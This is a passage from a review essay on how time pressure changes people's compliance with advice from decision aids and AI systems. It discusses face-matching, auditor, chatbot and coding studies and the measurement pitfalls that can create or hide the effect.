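Advice may act as a head start toward the recommended option or as extra evidence for it. An experimenter could not tell which from unhurried people's choices alone. The difference appears under time pressure, because a head start has its full effect at once, while extra evidence needs time to build up. With an aid that is right 70% of the time, unhurried people agree with the advice 73% of the time in both cases. Hurrying raises that rate to 83% if the advice is a head start and lowers it to 67% if it is extra evidence. Showing the advice first may therefore not be enough to make hurried people comply more.

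If people treat advice as extra evidence, that would also explain the awkward result in Rieger and Manzey's first luggage experiment. With a 95% reliable aid, hurrying would lower accuracy from 93% to 79%, almost as large a loss as without an aid.

Rice's results look more like people using advice as a trigger. If people hurry so much that a = 0.6, a head start of 0.3 carries them to the boundary, and they accept every recommendation. Their accuracy rises from 93% to 95% with a 95% reliable aid, but falls from 89% to 70% with a 70% reliable one. The drone task showed the same pattern. The milder hurry in the first table (a = 1) cannot reproduce the improvement, since it lowers accuracy even with the more reliable aid.

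The amount of time pressure might therefore explain why the drone and luggage experiments disagree, as Rieger and colleagues suggested. But it is easy to choose values that fit the results after seeing them. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to estimate each person's starting point, evidence and boundaries from their choices and response times, with and without time pressure.

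*Under Pressure*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University (van Rossum, 2025), attempted such a test with 74 people, who judged patterns resembling QR codes with advice from an AI or a human. Advice mainly shifted the starting point, and the shift towards agreement was stronger under time pressure. But the results for AI advice were mixed. People with enough time leaned away from the advice of an AI that was right only 60% of the time. Time pressure reduced this aversion, but it did not make people rely more on an AI that was right 80% of the time. The thesis supports the head-start account only weakly, because it is student work with a small sample.

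People may also set wider boundaries for some advisers than for others. In the X-ray experiments by van Maanen and colleagues, participants took longer over advice supposedly from an algorithm than over advice supposedly from people. The best explanation was that they wanted more evidence before responding to the algorithm; their starting points did not differ between the two sources. This caution could offset part of the effect of a deadline, so people who are wary of an AI may be slower to defer to it even when they are in a hurry.

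### Early or late help from a language model

The drift-diffusion model describes choices that take seconds. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, studied a longer task. They asked 393 online participants to act as city council members and decide whether to accept a company's offer to settle a dispute over water it had contaminated. Participants had seven documents, some untrustworthy or irrelevant, and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay defending their decision.

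Participants could use a chatbot that had access to the documents during the first third of the time, throughout, during the last third, or not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about how trustworthy they were, and lost points for inventions, repetition and writing errors. The average scores were:

| Access to the chatbot | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
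|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Last third | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| None | 2.8 | 5.8 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who got it at the end. With 30 minutes, people who started without it scored higher, although no single difference between the 30-minute groups was statistically significant. The evidence for this reversal is the pattern across all eight groups, which was clearly significant.

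Hurried writers gained little from getting the chatbot late. They added an average of only 0.7 arguments after it became available, and 38% said they could not use it effectively. Their situation was much like having two seconds to reconsider after a recommendation appears. Getting the chatbot early may have helped when time was short just by saving reading time, whether or not people gave its ideas special weight.

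The scores measure essay quality, so the overlap between an essay's wording and the chatbot's responses is a closer measure of compliance. Among participants whose essays overlapped at all, having 30 minutes instead of 10 hardly changed the amount. With early access, the overlap averaged 39% of the essay for those with 10 minutes and 36% for those with 30. With access throughout, it averaged 51% and 49%.

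This is hard to reconcile with the head-start illustration, in which more time lets people recover from a bad start. Participants who began with the chatbot had 20 more minutes in the long version, but the number of arguments they produced beyond those the chatbot gave them rose by less than a third of an argument on average. The increase was about two arguments for those who began alone.

In the essay task, the rate at which participants gathered evidence depended on what they saw first, whereas the illustration assumes that it does not. Participants who began alone went back to many more of the documents while writing when they had the longer limit, but those who started with the chatbot looked at hardly any more than chatbot-first participants with 10 minutes. The extra time could do little to reduce the chatbot's influence if participants did not use that time to look for other arguments.

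## How the choice of measure can create or hide the effect

People who hurry their first answers can disagree with a good aid more often, and so switch to its answer more often, without being more willing to accept its advice. The face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues shows how much this can matter.

### The face-matching experiment

Hua and colleagues recruited 129 US adults online and asked each to judge 78 pairs of faces. In half the pairs, both faces belonged to the same person. Each participant saw 26 pairs for 2 seconds, 26 for 5 and 26 for 10. After the faces disappeared, the participant answered "same" or "different" and said how sure they were. The screen then showed their answer and the aid's, and they could take as long as they liked to keep or change their own. The faces did not reappear, so participants had to reconsider from memory.

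The aid's answers came from a real facial recognition network that had classified all 78 pairs correctly. The researchers reversed its answers on six pairs that were hard for the network to classify, two for each viewing time. The aid was therefore right on 24 of the 26 pairs at each viewing time, or 92.3%, and the researchers told participants so.

Participants changed their decision on 17.7% of pairs seen for 2 seconds, 17.0% of those seen for 5 seconds and 14.8% of those seen for 10 seconds. The aid also improved their accuracy most when they had only 2 seconds. Hua and colleagues concluded that time pressure increased reliance on the aid. They also noted that hurried participants had more opportunity to change their decisions, because their first answers were less accurate.

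### Separating disagreement from switching

The results that Hua and colleagues published allow a rough estimate of how much this extra opportunity matters. If people only ever change to the aid's answer, then:

share of decisions changed = share of first answers that disagree with the aid × switch rate

When participants changed a decision, they almost always switched to the aid's answer. They changed about 1,660 decisions in the whole experiment, 1,651 of them to match the aid.

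For each viewing time, the paper gives the accuracy of the final answers and the average accuracy of the first and final answers. The accuracy of the first answers is therefore twice the average minus the final accuracy. For 2 seconds, this is 2 × 70.2 − 77.6 = 62.8%, so 37.2% of first answers were wrong. If 37.2% of first answers also disagreed with the aid, the switch rate was 17.7 / 37.2, or about 48%.

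| | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, first and final answers | 70.2% | 72.4% | 73.7% |
| Final accuracy | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| First-answer accuracy | 62.8% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Disagreement with the aid (approximate) | 37% | 35% | 32% |
| Decisions changed | 17.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |
| **Switch rate (approximate)** | **48%** | **49%** | **46%** |

The switch rate hardly changes with the time limit. If participants with 2 seconds had switched at the same rate as those with 10 seconds, they would still have changed 17.0% of their decisions. On these figures, more frequent disagreement accounts for about three-quarters of the increase from 14.8% to 17.7%.

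This calculation assumes that participants disagreed with the aid as often as they were wrong. Disagreeing meant being wrong on the 24 pairs the aid judged correctly, but being right on the other two. The rates of disagreement and error are therefore equal only if participants were right half the time on those two pairs.

If instead their first answers were right on 40% of those pairs with 2 seconds and 50% with 10 seconds, the switch rates would be about 50% and 46%, and more frequent disagreement would explain only half of the increase. But the four-point gap is within the rough margin of error, so the results fit either a small rise in willingness to switch or none. Hua and colleagues' public data would allow an exact calculation.

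The switch rate also stayed flat in the earlier drift-diffusion illustration when people hurried only their first answer. Participants in the face-matching experiment had unlimited time to consider the advice, so the results do not show what would happen if a queue shortened that time too.

The same calculation shows that confidence affected people's willingness to switch. Participants changed 30% of the first answers they called guesses, but only 7% of those they were definitely sure of. Their guesses were right 57% of the time and their sure answers 74% of the time, so they disagreed with the aid on about 43% and 26% of pairs. When the aid disagreed, they therefore switched on about 70% of guesses and 25% of sure answers, a gap far too large for the approximation to explain.

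Participants were about equally confident at all three viewing times, although those who had only 2 seconds were less accurate. This similar confidence may be why the switch rate hardly changed.

### An easier test leaves fewer chances to switch

The first attempt by Hua and colleagues, which used easier faces, found no significant effect. An honours thesis with a similar design, *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use* (Hua, 2023), shows why an easy test could hide an effect. Hua tested 56 psychology students at the University of Adelaide, using the same viewing times and another aid that was 92.3% accurate.

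The students changed their decision on 8.2% of pairs when they had 2 seconds, 6.7% with 5 seconds and 7.1% with 10 seconds, and the differences were not statistically significant. Their first answers were right 84.5% of the time, so the average student had only about four wrong answers to correct in 26 pairs, compared with nine for the average participant in the later experiment.

Dividing the average share of decisions changed by the error rate gives a switch rate of about 47%, almost the same as with the harder faces. But this approximation is less reliable here, because people who usually recognise the right answer also disagree with the aid on most of its mistakes. In another experiment in the thesis, which had no viewing limit, participants' first answers were right on about 78% of the pairs the aid got wrong. If the same was true of the students, their switch rate was closer to 37%.

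With either figure, the students changed less than half as many decisions as the later participants, largely because they disagreed with the aid less often. Much of this difference would appear even if both groups were equally willing to switch. An experimenter who counted only changed decisions might still conclude that difficult faces make people far more compliant.

### Following the aid's mistakes

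Hua and colleagues expected hurried participants to accept more of the aid's mistakes. On the pairs the aid got wrong, participants' final answers were less accurate than their first ones at every viewing time, but the drop was not significantly larger under time pressure (p = 0.29).

However, accuracy on these pairs fell by 44% of first-answer accuracy with 2 seconds, 45% with 5 seconds and 31% with 10 seconds. These figures are roughly the switch rates for wrong advice, since they measure the share of right first answers that participants gave up. They suggest that people may resist wrong advice better after a longer look at the faces.

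The statistical test compared drops in accuracy in percentage points, which can hide a difference in switch rates. Suppose the aid is wrong on 100 cases, and hurried people first answer 40 of them correctly but then switch away from 44% of those answers. Their accuracy falls by about 18 points. If unhurried people first answer 50 correctly and switch away from 31%, theirs falls by about 16. The switch rates differ by 13 points but the drops differ by only about two, because the hurried people had fewer right answers to lose.

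The evidence for a difference is still weak. In the whole experiment, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one on these pairs only 138 times, or about 46 times for each viewing time. Hua and colleagues say that the aid's small number of mistakes could explain their non-significant result, and they call for experiments in which the aid makes more mistakes.

### Different conclusions from the same answers

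The same answers from the face-matching experiment can seem to show that time pressure raises compliance, lowers it or does very little:

| Measure | 2 seconds | 10 seconds | With less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed | 17.7% | 14.8% | Higher |
| Switch rate (approximate) | 48% | 46% | Nearly the same |
| Agreement rate (approximate) | 81% | 82% | Slightly lower, if different |
| Accuracy gained after seeing the advice | 14.8 points | 12.2 points | Higher |
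| Final accuracy | 77.6% | 79.8% | Lower |

With 2 seconds, about 63% of first answers already matched the aid, and participants changed another 18% to match it. With 10 seconds, the figures were about 68% and 15%. Hurried participants switched to the aid's answer more often, but their final answers still matched it less often because fewer of their first answers had.

If one experiment measures the agreement rate and another measures the share of changed decisions, their results could appear to conflict even if the participants behaved identically.

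*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the switch rate, expressed as a probability. Because this rate does not show whether people follow the right advice, the paper also distinguishes reliance loss, the harm from following an AI too much or too little, from discrimination loss, the harm from following it in the wrong cases.

In the earlier hotel review illustration, the participant switched in 8 of 20 disagreements with or without a time limit, but ended with 12 correct decisions without the limit and 10 with it.

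A perfect judge, who could tell from the text when the AI was right, would get all 20 decisions right by switching 10 times, or 18 right if allowed only eight switches. That difference of two decisions is the participant's reliance loss, which is the same with or without the time limit. Their discrimination loss, however, rises from six decisions to eight under the time limit. Time pressure therefore made the participant worse at choosing when to comply without changing how often they complied.

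Haduong and Smith measured responses to right and wrong advice separately. Across all their groups, pressure was associated with worse resistance to wrong advice but had no clear effect on how often people took right advice. They defined pressure to include the threat of losing money as well as the time limit, so this result does not isolate the effect of time.

Researchers can also measure accuracy only in cases where the person first disagreed with the aid, as *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) does. In the face-matching experiment, this accuracy was about 50%. The aid was right in about 90% of these cases, so participants would have done far better by always accepting its answer. They kept a wrong first answer despite correct advice roughly 1,500 times, but gave up a right answer for wrong advice only 138 times. Their main problem was underreliance, regardless of how long they had looked at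 the faces.

Measures of effort and use can also mislead. The missile planners requested more automated drafts under time pressure, but they could discard them, so more requests don't necessarily mean more compliance. Hurried people search medical images less even without an aid, so searching less with an aid may not be due to the aid.

### Measuring reliance over several hours

Accepted and rejected recommendations are harder to count when people consult an AI many times during one task. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) instead estimated how much of the work people passed to the AI. They asked 40 freelance developers to build web applications with any AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and the other half four.

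The researchers recorded the developers' screens, mouse actions and keystrokes, divided the work into steps, and estimated how many steps an average person would have needed without AI:

offloading score = (steps without AI − steps with AI) / steps without AI

A developer who took 12 steps on a job that would otherwise have taken 20 would score 8 / 20 = 0.4.

The average score was 0.45 with one hour and 0.31 with four hours, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.018). The fraction of AI code retained was 0.15 with one hour and 0.05 with four, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.072). Developers' ratings of their own mental load were almost the same in both groups.

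Padmakumar and colleagues say that their score detected an increase in reliance that the other measures missed, but one of those measures, retained code, was also about three times as high on average in the one-hour group. With only 20 people per group, chance can easily put a measure on either side of the usual threshold for significance.

They also assumed from earlier research, including the face-matching experiment, that time pressure increases reliance, and used this to test whether their score worked. Citing the result as proof of the effect would therefore be circular unless the score is valid on other grounds. In their other checks, people rated more than 85% of a sample of the estimated steps as plausible. But the score measures how much work people hand over, and a developer can hand over a lot while rejecting much of what comes back.

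### Time taken and time allowed

Researchers often record how long people take to decide, but this does not show how people would decide with more or less time. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, gave 23 healthcare professionals unlimited time to decide whether to admit or discharge ten invented patients with cancer and COVID-19. A real clinical tool recommended an answer for each patient.

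For the first five patients, the professionals saw the recommendation and a severity score. For the other five, they also saw charts explaining it. The median times were:

| | Agreed with the tool | Opposed the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 48 seconds | 61 seconds |
| With explanation | 38 seconds | 84 seconds |

When the tool gave explanations, opposing it took 46 seconds longer than agreeing with it, a statistically significant difference. This does not show that having more time led people to oppose the tool. A doctor who already agrees can answer at once, while one who sees a problem may go back to the blood results. Harder cases could also explain part of the gap.

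Suppose the professionals agree with the tool in 80 of 100 cases, taking 38 seconds each time, and disagree in the other 20, taking 84 seconds each time. If a researcher divided the decisions at 60 seconds, the agreement rate would be 100% among the quick decisions and 0% among the slow ones. Yet nobody had a deadline, and telling the professionals to spend another minute on the quick decisions might not have changed any of their answers.

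A real 60-second deadline would interrupt the people who were about to oppose the tool, but their decision times do not show what they would do instead. Some might accept its recommendation, and others might stick to their first impression of the patient. Testing this requires an experiment that imposes the deadline.

Wysocki and colleagues interpreted faster agreement when explanations were shown as a sign of overreliance. But they did not record the professionals' own answers first, so the professionals may have agreed quickly because they had already reached the same decision. The explanations also always came in the second half, when the professionals were used to the format.

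The tool wrongly recommended discharge for one patient in each half. Fifteen of the 23 professionals (65%) followed the wrong recommendation when it came without an explanation, and 11 (48%) did when it came with one. With only one such patient in each half, the gap could easily come from differences between the patients, but there is no sign here that quicker agreement went with more overreliance.

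### What a study needs to report

When a task has two possible answers, a person's first answer, the advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis list them to compare definitions of appropriate reliance. If researchers published all eight counts for each time limit, readers could calculate the agreement rate, the switch rates for right and wrong advice, and the accuracy before and after the advice.

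Studies are difficult to compare because they report different measures. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy and 13 reported overreliance, but only eight reported the agreement rate and only eight reported the switch rate.

The useful measure also depends on the question. A psychologist studying whether time pressure makes people more willing to accept advice needs the switch rate. A border agency that wants to know how many impostors get past both the officer and the system needs to count every wrong match that both accept, including those the officer would have accepted alone.

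In advice-first experiments, the unaided comparison group must work under the same time limits as the aided group. If only the aided group is hurried, the comparison mixes the effect of the advice with the effect of hurrying.

Even with the right groups, the calculation can produce a false effect. *Beyond AI advice* counts acceptance as zero for any case where everyone in the unaided group already agrees with the AI, although nobody could have moved toward the AI's answer.

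Suppose people accept half of all advice they disagree with, however much time they have, and a case counts as 0% acceptance if everyone already agrees with the advice. If an unhurried group is unanimous in this way on four cases out of ten, its average acceptance rate is (6 × 50% + 4 × 0%) / 10 = 30%. If a hurried group makes more mistakes and is unanimous on only one case, its average is 45%. Time pressure seems to increase acceptance by 15 percentage points, when it has only reduced the number of unanimous cases. Leaving those cases out would give 50% for both groups.

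Studies also need to report the time allowed before and after the advice separately from the time people took. In the hotel review experiment, people finished well before the 30-second limit but still worked faster because of it.

Finally, the aid has to make enough mistakes to show whether hurried people catch fewer of them. An experiment would need about 210 disagreements per time limit to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the switch rate for wrong advice from 31% to 44%, assuming the disagreements are independent. The face-matching experiment had about 115. Showing each person 52 pairs at each viewing time instead of 26 would provide enough without adding people or making the aid less reliable.

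## How the task, the aid and the person change the effect

Two experimenters could put people under time pressure at the same stage and measure compliance the same way, but still get different results because one gave students an easy puzzle and a poor aid while the other gave accountants a hard case and a good aid.

A feature of the task, the aid or the person is a moderator only if it interacts with time pressure, changing the size or direction of its effect on compliance. A feature that raises compliance by the same amount with or without a deadline is not a moderator, because its effect only adds to that of time pressure.

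To find out whether a feature of the task, the aid or the person changes the effect of time pressure, an experimenter has to vary both that feature and the time available. Most of the research on difficulty, stakes, trust and personality gave everyone the same amount of time, so it can only suggest where a deadline might matter more.

### Auditors with a deadline, a hard case and the risk of a lawsuit

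The undated manuscript *The Effect of Time Pressure, Task Complexity and Litigation Risk* reports an experiment that varied all three factors among 235 auditors from two of the Big 4 accounting firms in the United States. Each auditor examined a manufacturer's accounts and estimated how much of the money its customers owed would go unpaid. The auditors proposed a correction to the accounts, saw a decision aid's figure and could then revise their proposals. The researchers said the aid had been correct 8 times out of 10.

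In the final pilot test, the short time limit was two standard deviations below the average time auditors had needed, and the long limit was two standard deviations above it. If completion times followed a bell curve, only about 2% of auditors would normally have finished within the short limit. To make the task more complex, the researchers presented the same financial information in prose instead of tables. They also told some auditors that a lawsuit was much more likely and would cost much more if they got the figure wrong.

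The average weight of advice was:

| | Plenty of time | Little time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables, low risk of a lawsuit | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Tables, high risk of a lawsuit | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Prose, low risk of a lawsuit | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Prose, high risk of a lawsuit | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.37 |

Overall, time pressure raised the weight of advice from 0.31 to 0.73. An auditor who first proposed a correction of $1 million and then saw a recommendation of $2 million would end up at $1.31 million with plenty of time and $1.73 million with little. Complexity raised the average weight from 0.43 to 0.60, and the risk of a lawsuit raised it from 0.37 to 0.66.

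Neither complexity nor the risk of a lawsuit significantly changed the effect of time pressure on its own (p = 0.73 and p = 0.72), but all three interacted significantly (p = 0.006). For hurried auditors, complexity added 0.22 to the weight of advice when the risk of a lawsuit was low but only 0.11 when it was high. The researchers suggest that each new pressure adds less once auditors already rely heavily on the aid. The scale's maximum of 1 may also have left little room for a further increase.

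It is therefore hard to say whether the effects are additive. Time pressure closed 42% of the gap between the auditors' average score and 1 with tables and low risk, and 82% with prose and high risk. By this measure, its effect was about twice as large in the harder, riskier case. The researchers warn against comparing the sizes of differences in this score, but calling the effects additive requires that comparison.

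The effect of time pressure is surprisingly large, at about two standard deviations. Each auditor judged only one case, and the researchers gave $50 to charity for each participant regardless of performance, so the auditors gained nothing by being accurate. The standard deviations in the text differ from those in the table for three of the eight groups.

The result fits poorly with the head-start account, in which hurried people tend to keep the answer they already have. These auditors gave their own answer first and still moved much further towards the aid's when hurried. A single time limit seems to have covered the whole task, so they may have rushed their first estimate and not trusted it.

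The manuscript cites work as recent as 2014, but its data are probably older. *The Effect of Litigation Risk and Task Complexity on the Auditors' Reliance* (Abdallah, Gomaa and Ramadan, 2022) attributes an experiment with the same number of Big 4 auditors to Gomaa (2005). Auditors who use AI every day might respond differently.

### When a harder task makes people comply more

The auditors' task was complex because the information was awkward to read. In visual tasks, difficulty usually means the right answer is hard to see.

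Tunstall and Rice varied time pressure and the difficulty of a search, and found that complying under pressure was more useful when the target was hard to find. The finding is about the benefit of complying, which can differ between easy and hard targets even if people comply equally often on both. A hurried person who can spot an easy target at a glance gains little from the aid, and does worse by following it when it is wrong.

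People seem to understand this, at least when they know how accurate the aid is. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) gave Australian students an algorithm that was right 70% of the time on both easy and hard items. They did not vary time pressure. In the first two experiments, 55 students judged whether mammograms showed cancer and 32 judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. The algorithm's suggestion appeared automatically on some items.

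On easy items, the students were right about 90% of the time and mostly overruled the algorithm when it was wrong. On hard items, the suggestion raised their accuracy to about 60%, below the 70% they would have scored by always accepting it.

In the next experiment, 162 students had to press a key and wait one second to see the suggestion. They asked for it on about 8% of easy items. On hard items, students who had practised only with easy ones asked 30% of the time. Those who had also practised with hard items, and had seen how badly they did, asked 40% of the time. When students asked on a hard item, their average rate of agreement with the algorithm was at least 83% in every group.

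Some students wanted to beat the algorithm and saw its help as a crutch. In a final experiment with 65 students, Liang and colleagues told half that they could get 70% of the hard items right by using the algorithm. These students asked for help on 56% of hard items, compared with 47% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A deadline could increase these requests, because hurried students would probably do worse alone, or reduce them, because the one-second wait would take up a larger share of their time. An experimenter could separate these effects by making the suggestion appear at once for some students and after a delay for others.

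### When a harder task makes people comply less

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) found that people depended less on an aid when problems were harder. The researchers had expected the opposite. Students steered a ship on a screen to avoid hitting another ship. In the first experiment, with 72 students, the aid recommended a left or right turn after 16 seconds, and the student then had 8 seconds to act. The aid was right on 28 of the 32 problems that called for a turn.

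The second experiment sorted the problems by difficulty. The hardest were those in which the ships would pass very close together, which made it difficult to tell which turn was safer. Students complied less on these problems. Pharmer and colleagues explain that the aid also made more mistakes on them, which reduced students' trust and therefore their compliance.

Trust may be only part of the explanation, since its correlation with compliance was fairly low in both experiments. Pharmer and colleagues also describe an analysis of many earlier experiments, in which Patton and Wickens found that people who trusted an aid more did not reliably depend on it more. Changes in an aid's reliability also affected trust more than twice as much as they affected dependence.

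Difficulty can thus increase or decrease compliance. People need more help with hard problems and may rely even on a poor aid, which Wickens and Dixon compared to a "concrete life preserver". But the aid may also fail on hard problems, and people who see it fail may stop following its advice. Liang and colleagues used an algorithm that was equally accurate on easy and hard items, and told the students so, whereas the ship aid got worse as the problems got harder.

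Neither experiment varied time pressure, but an invented example shows how a deadline might interact with difficulty. A passport officer checks some travellers against recent photos and others against photos that are nearly ten years old. The last two columns show how many percentage points of accuracy the officer would gain or lose by accepting every recommendation:

| | Officer alone, unhurried | Officer alone, hurried | Aid | Gain, unhurried | Gain, hurried |
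|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent photo | 98% | 94% | 90% | −8 | −4 |
| Old photo, aid copes well | 80% | 65% | 90% | +10 | +25 |
| Old photo, aid also struggles | 80% | 65% | 70% | −10 | +5 |

Hurrying raises the benefit of complying by 4 points for recent photos and 15 points for old ones. This holds even if the aid is less accurate on old photos, in which case complying on those photos is the better policy only when there is a queue. Time pressure should therefore raise compliance more on hard tasks, provided it reduces people's own accuracy more on those tasks and they notice.

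The auditor experiment gives this prediction little support. Time pressure raised the average weight of advice by 0.41 when the information was in tables and by 0.43 when it was in prose. But the researchers did not report how accurate the auditors' first estimates were, so we can't tell whether hurrying reduced accuracy more with prose than with tables.

People's beliefs about a task's difficulty may matter as much as the difficulty itself. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Schwark and colleagues in which people used an aid more when a search was labelled "difficult", whether or not it actually was. A deadline might have the same effect if people take it as a sign that the task will be too hard for them.

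### High stakes and who takes the blame

The auditors complied more when a mistake could lead to an expensive lawsuit, even when they had plenty of time. According to the earlier arithmetic, people who have time to check should instead check more and comply less when an error would have worse consequences.

Auditors may follow a decision aid partly because doing so can protect them. *The Effect of Time Pressure, Task Complexity and Litigation Risk* cites research suggesting that jurors treat a firm's decision aid as a standard of good practice, and blame auditors more for missing an error if they departed from it.

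Suppose an auditor believes their own estimate has a 20% chance of being badly wrong and the aid's has a 30% chance. If a court would award $2 million against an auditor who ignored the aid but $1 million against one who followed it, the expected cost is $400,000 for ignoring the aid and $300,000 for following it. The auditor therefore expects to lose less money by following the aid, even though they think its estimate is more likely to be badly wrong.

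High stakes could have the opposite effect if people are to blame for accepting bad advice. In the air traffic experiments by Strickland and colleagues, accepting a wrong recommendation carried a far larger penalty than other errors, and participants still took in information about the aircraft before responding. In the experiment by Schwark and colleagues, people also tended to rely on themselves when a search labelled difficult offered a larger reward.

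The other evidence from auditors is mixed. Gomaa, Hunton and Rose (2008) reported in *The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance* that 118 audit practitioners relied more on an aid when the risk of a lawsuit was high. But a 2014 investigation by Hunton's former university found him guilty of misconduct, and Retraction Watch later counted 37 retractions of his work. The 2008 result should carry little weight unless others can repeat it.

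Abdallah and colleagues found no such effect among 80 auditors in Egypt. They told some auditors that a mistake carried a 95% chance of a lawsuit and others that the chance was 5%. Reported reliance was almost the same in both groups (p = 0.911), and the effect of complexity was not significant either (p = 0.256). Abdallah and colleagues asked auditors to rate statements about relying on aids, whereas the American researchers measured how far auditors moved a figure. Both results could be correct, since people may not know how much a risk would influence them, and lawsuits may worry Egyptian auditors less.

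By contrast, an older experiment (Ashton, 1990) found that pressure to perform well made people rely on an aid less. The manuscript on the 235 auditors attributes this to a contest that rewarded the best performers and to an aid that was right only half the time. A person who copies the aid cannot beat others who do the same, so anyone who wants to win has to depart from it.

None of these other experiments tested stakes and time pressure in combination. Haduong and Smith used a threatened loss and a time limit in their hotel review task, but in separate rounds, so their results do not show whether a threatened loss changes the effect of a time limit.

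Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) registered a trial, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, that can test the effect of penalties but not of time pressure, because everyone gets the same amount of time. The plan is for 400 people to count objects in pictures with an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. Participants earn 25 cents for each correct answer and lose 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents for each wrong one, depending on their group. In October 2026, the registry still listed the trial as ongoing and gave no results.

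The design would suit a test of time pressure if it had a second time limit. Someone who always follows the AI earns an average of 12.5 cents per picture with the smallest penalty and 4.2 cents with the largest, so following it earns more than making no guess in every group. The software also records separately whether people look at the recommendation and whether they use a button to fill it in, whereas the missile experiment counted requests.

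### What people know about the aid's reliability

The drone task, the joke experiment and van Rossum's thesis all varied both time pressure and the aid's reliability. Together they are good evidence that reliability affects whether complying under pressure is wise, but they are not good evidence that a deadline consistently raises compliance more for one kind of aid than for another.

People can only respond to the reliability they know about, and what a researcher tells them may differ from what they experience. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers, who told people that an aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, although the true figure was always 75%. After using the aid, people who had been told 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while those who had been told 90% estimated it more accurately. Perhaps the high figure offset a tendency to remember the aid's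 mistakes better than its successes.

In a short experiment, experience is also a poor guide to an aid's reliability. An aid that is right 85% of the time has about an 18% chance of making at most one mistake in 20 cases, so some participants will reasonably think it is 95% reliable. Others will see five or six mistakes and stop relying on it.

Zhang and colleagues tested how people use what they have learned about an aid's reliability. In their first experiment, 36 students in Taiwan decided whether 1,200 shapes looked more like a circle or an ellipse. They had no aid in one session, an aid that was right 82% of the time in another, and an aid that was right half the time in a third. A different cartoon figure represented each aid, and the students learned after every shape whether they had been right. They had up to two seconds to answer in all three sessions, so the experiment did not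 test the effect of time pressure.

The study compared how efficiently students worked with and without help, taking response times into account. Correct suggestions generally didn't make students more efficient, except on difficult shapes. Students were slower with the 50% reliable aid than with none. This suggests that even useless advice takes time to ignore, which would be a more serious problem under a deadline.

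In a second experiment, aids of different reliability appeared in random order. The aid's overall reliability then mattered less, and whether the particular suggestion was right mattered more. A worker who uses several systems in a busy shift might similarly lose track of which ones are reliable.

The first experiment is less informative about compliance than it could have been, because Zhang and colleagues excluded four of the 36 students. On difficult shapes, these students were right less than half the time when the better aid was wrong. There were only two possible answers, so they followed its wrong suggestions more than half the time. The researchers took this as a sign that the students were not engaged in the task, but heavy overreliance on the aid could also have produced this result.

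An aid's advice can also be easier to accept when people understand it. In the first ship experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told students that the aid took the rules of navigation into account, and these students complied more than participants in an earlier study who weren't told this. In the second experiment, showing the aid's confidence level for each recommendation brought no benefit. In the earlier study, people accepted 89% of recommendations to turn right, as the rules require, but only 63% of recommendations to break the rules by turning left. Hurried navigators might rely on the rules even more, and so reject the aid when an exception is needed. This is a guess, because everyone in these experiments had the same amount of time.

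### People who pass decisions on

Some people prefer to leave decisions to others, a tendency psychologists call buckpassing. Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Passing the Buck to AI* with a questionnaire that includes statements such as "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me." They also measured vigilance, a tendency to gather and weigh information thoroughly before deciding.

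The 810 online volunteers then judged whether statements about food were facts or myths. For each statement, they could choose to see ChatGPT's answer and its explanation. People who scored higher on buckpassing were more likely to look at the answer, spent less time on the explanation and said they relied on ChatGPT more. More vigilant people spent longer on the explanations.

These are correlations, and looking at an answer does not mean accepting it, since someone may look to confirm an opinion they already hold. People who describe themselves as buckpassers in one questionnaire may also be more willing to say in another that they relied on an AI.

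Mei and colleagues did not vary time pressure, but the theory behind their questionnaire suggests that it should matter. Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who developed the theory, saw these patterns as ways of coping with the stress of a decision. Everyone can use all of them but tends to favour one. If a deadline adds stress, it might lead buckpassers to hand over more decisions. Vigilant people might try to keep reading the explanations until time runs out. A third pattern, hypervigilance, is an anxious and hasty search for a way out. The manuscript on the 235 auditors cites research in which time pressure brought it on. A hypervigilant person might hastily accept the aid's answer or might miss it.

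Buckpassing might help explain the stable tendency to overrely in the alien medicine puzzles, but Swaroop and colleagues did not report testing this. An experimenter could test it by giving people the buckpassing questionnaire, then randomly assigning them a short or long time limit.

### Confidence, workload and age

People follow advice more when they doubt their own answer, as participants did in the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues cite research by De Vries and colleagues in which the gap between people's trust in a system and their confidence in themselves was a good predictor of whether they handed over control.

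A deadline should therefore raise compliance most when it makes people lose confidence in their own judgment. But people do not always notice that hurrying makes them less accurate, and in the face-matching experiment their confidence hardly changed. Telling hurried people their own error rate might make them comply more, just as practice with the hard dots made the Australian students comply more.

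Workload may strengthen the effect of a good aid. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Gamble and colleagues in which a highly reliable aid improved accuracy most when people had a lot to think about. People may have complied more, or they may have made more errors for the aid to correct. A second task takes up time as well as attention, so separating workload from time pressure would require one group with a second task and plenty of time, and another with one task and a short deadline.

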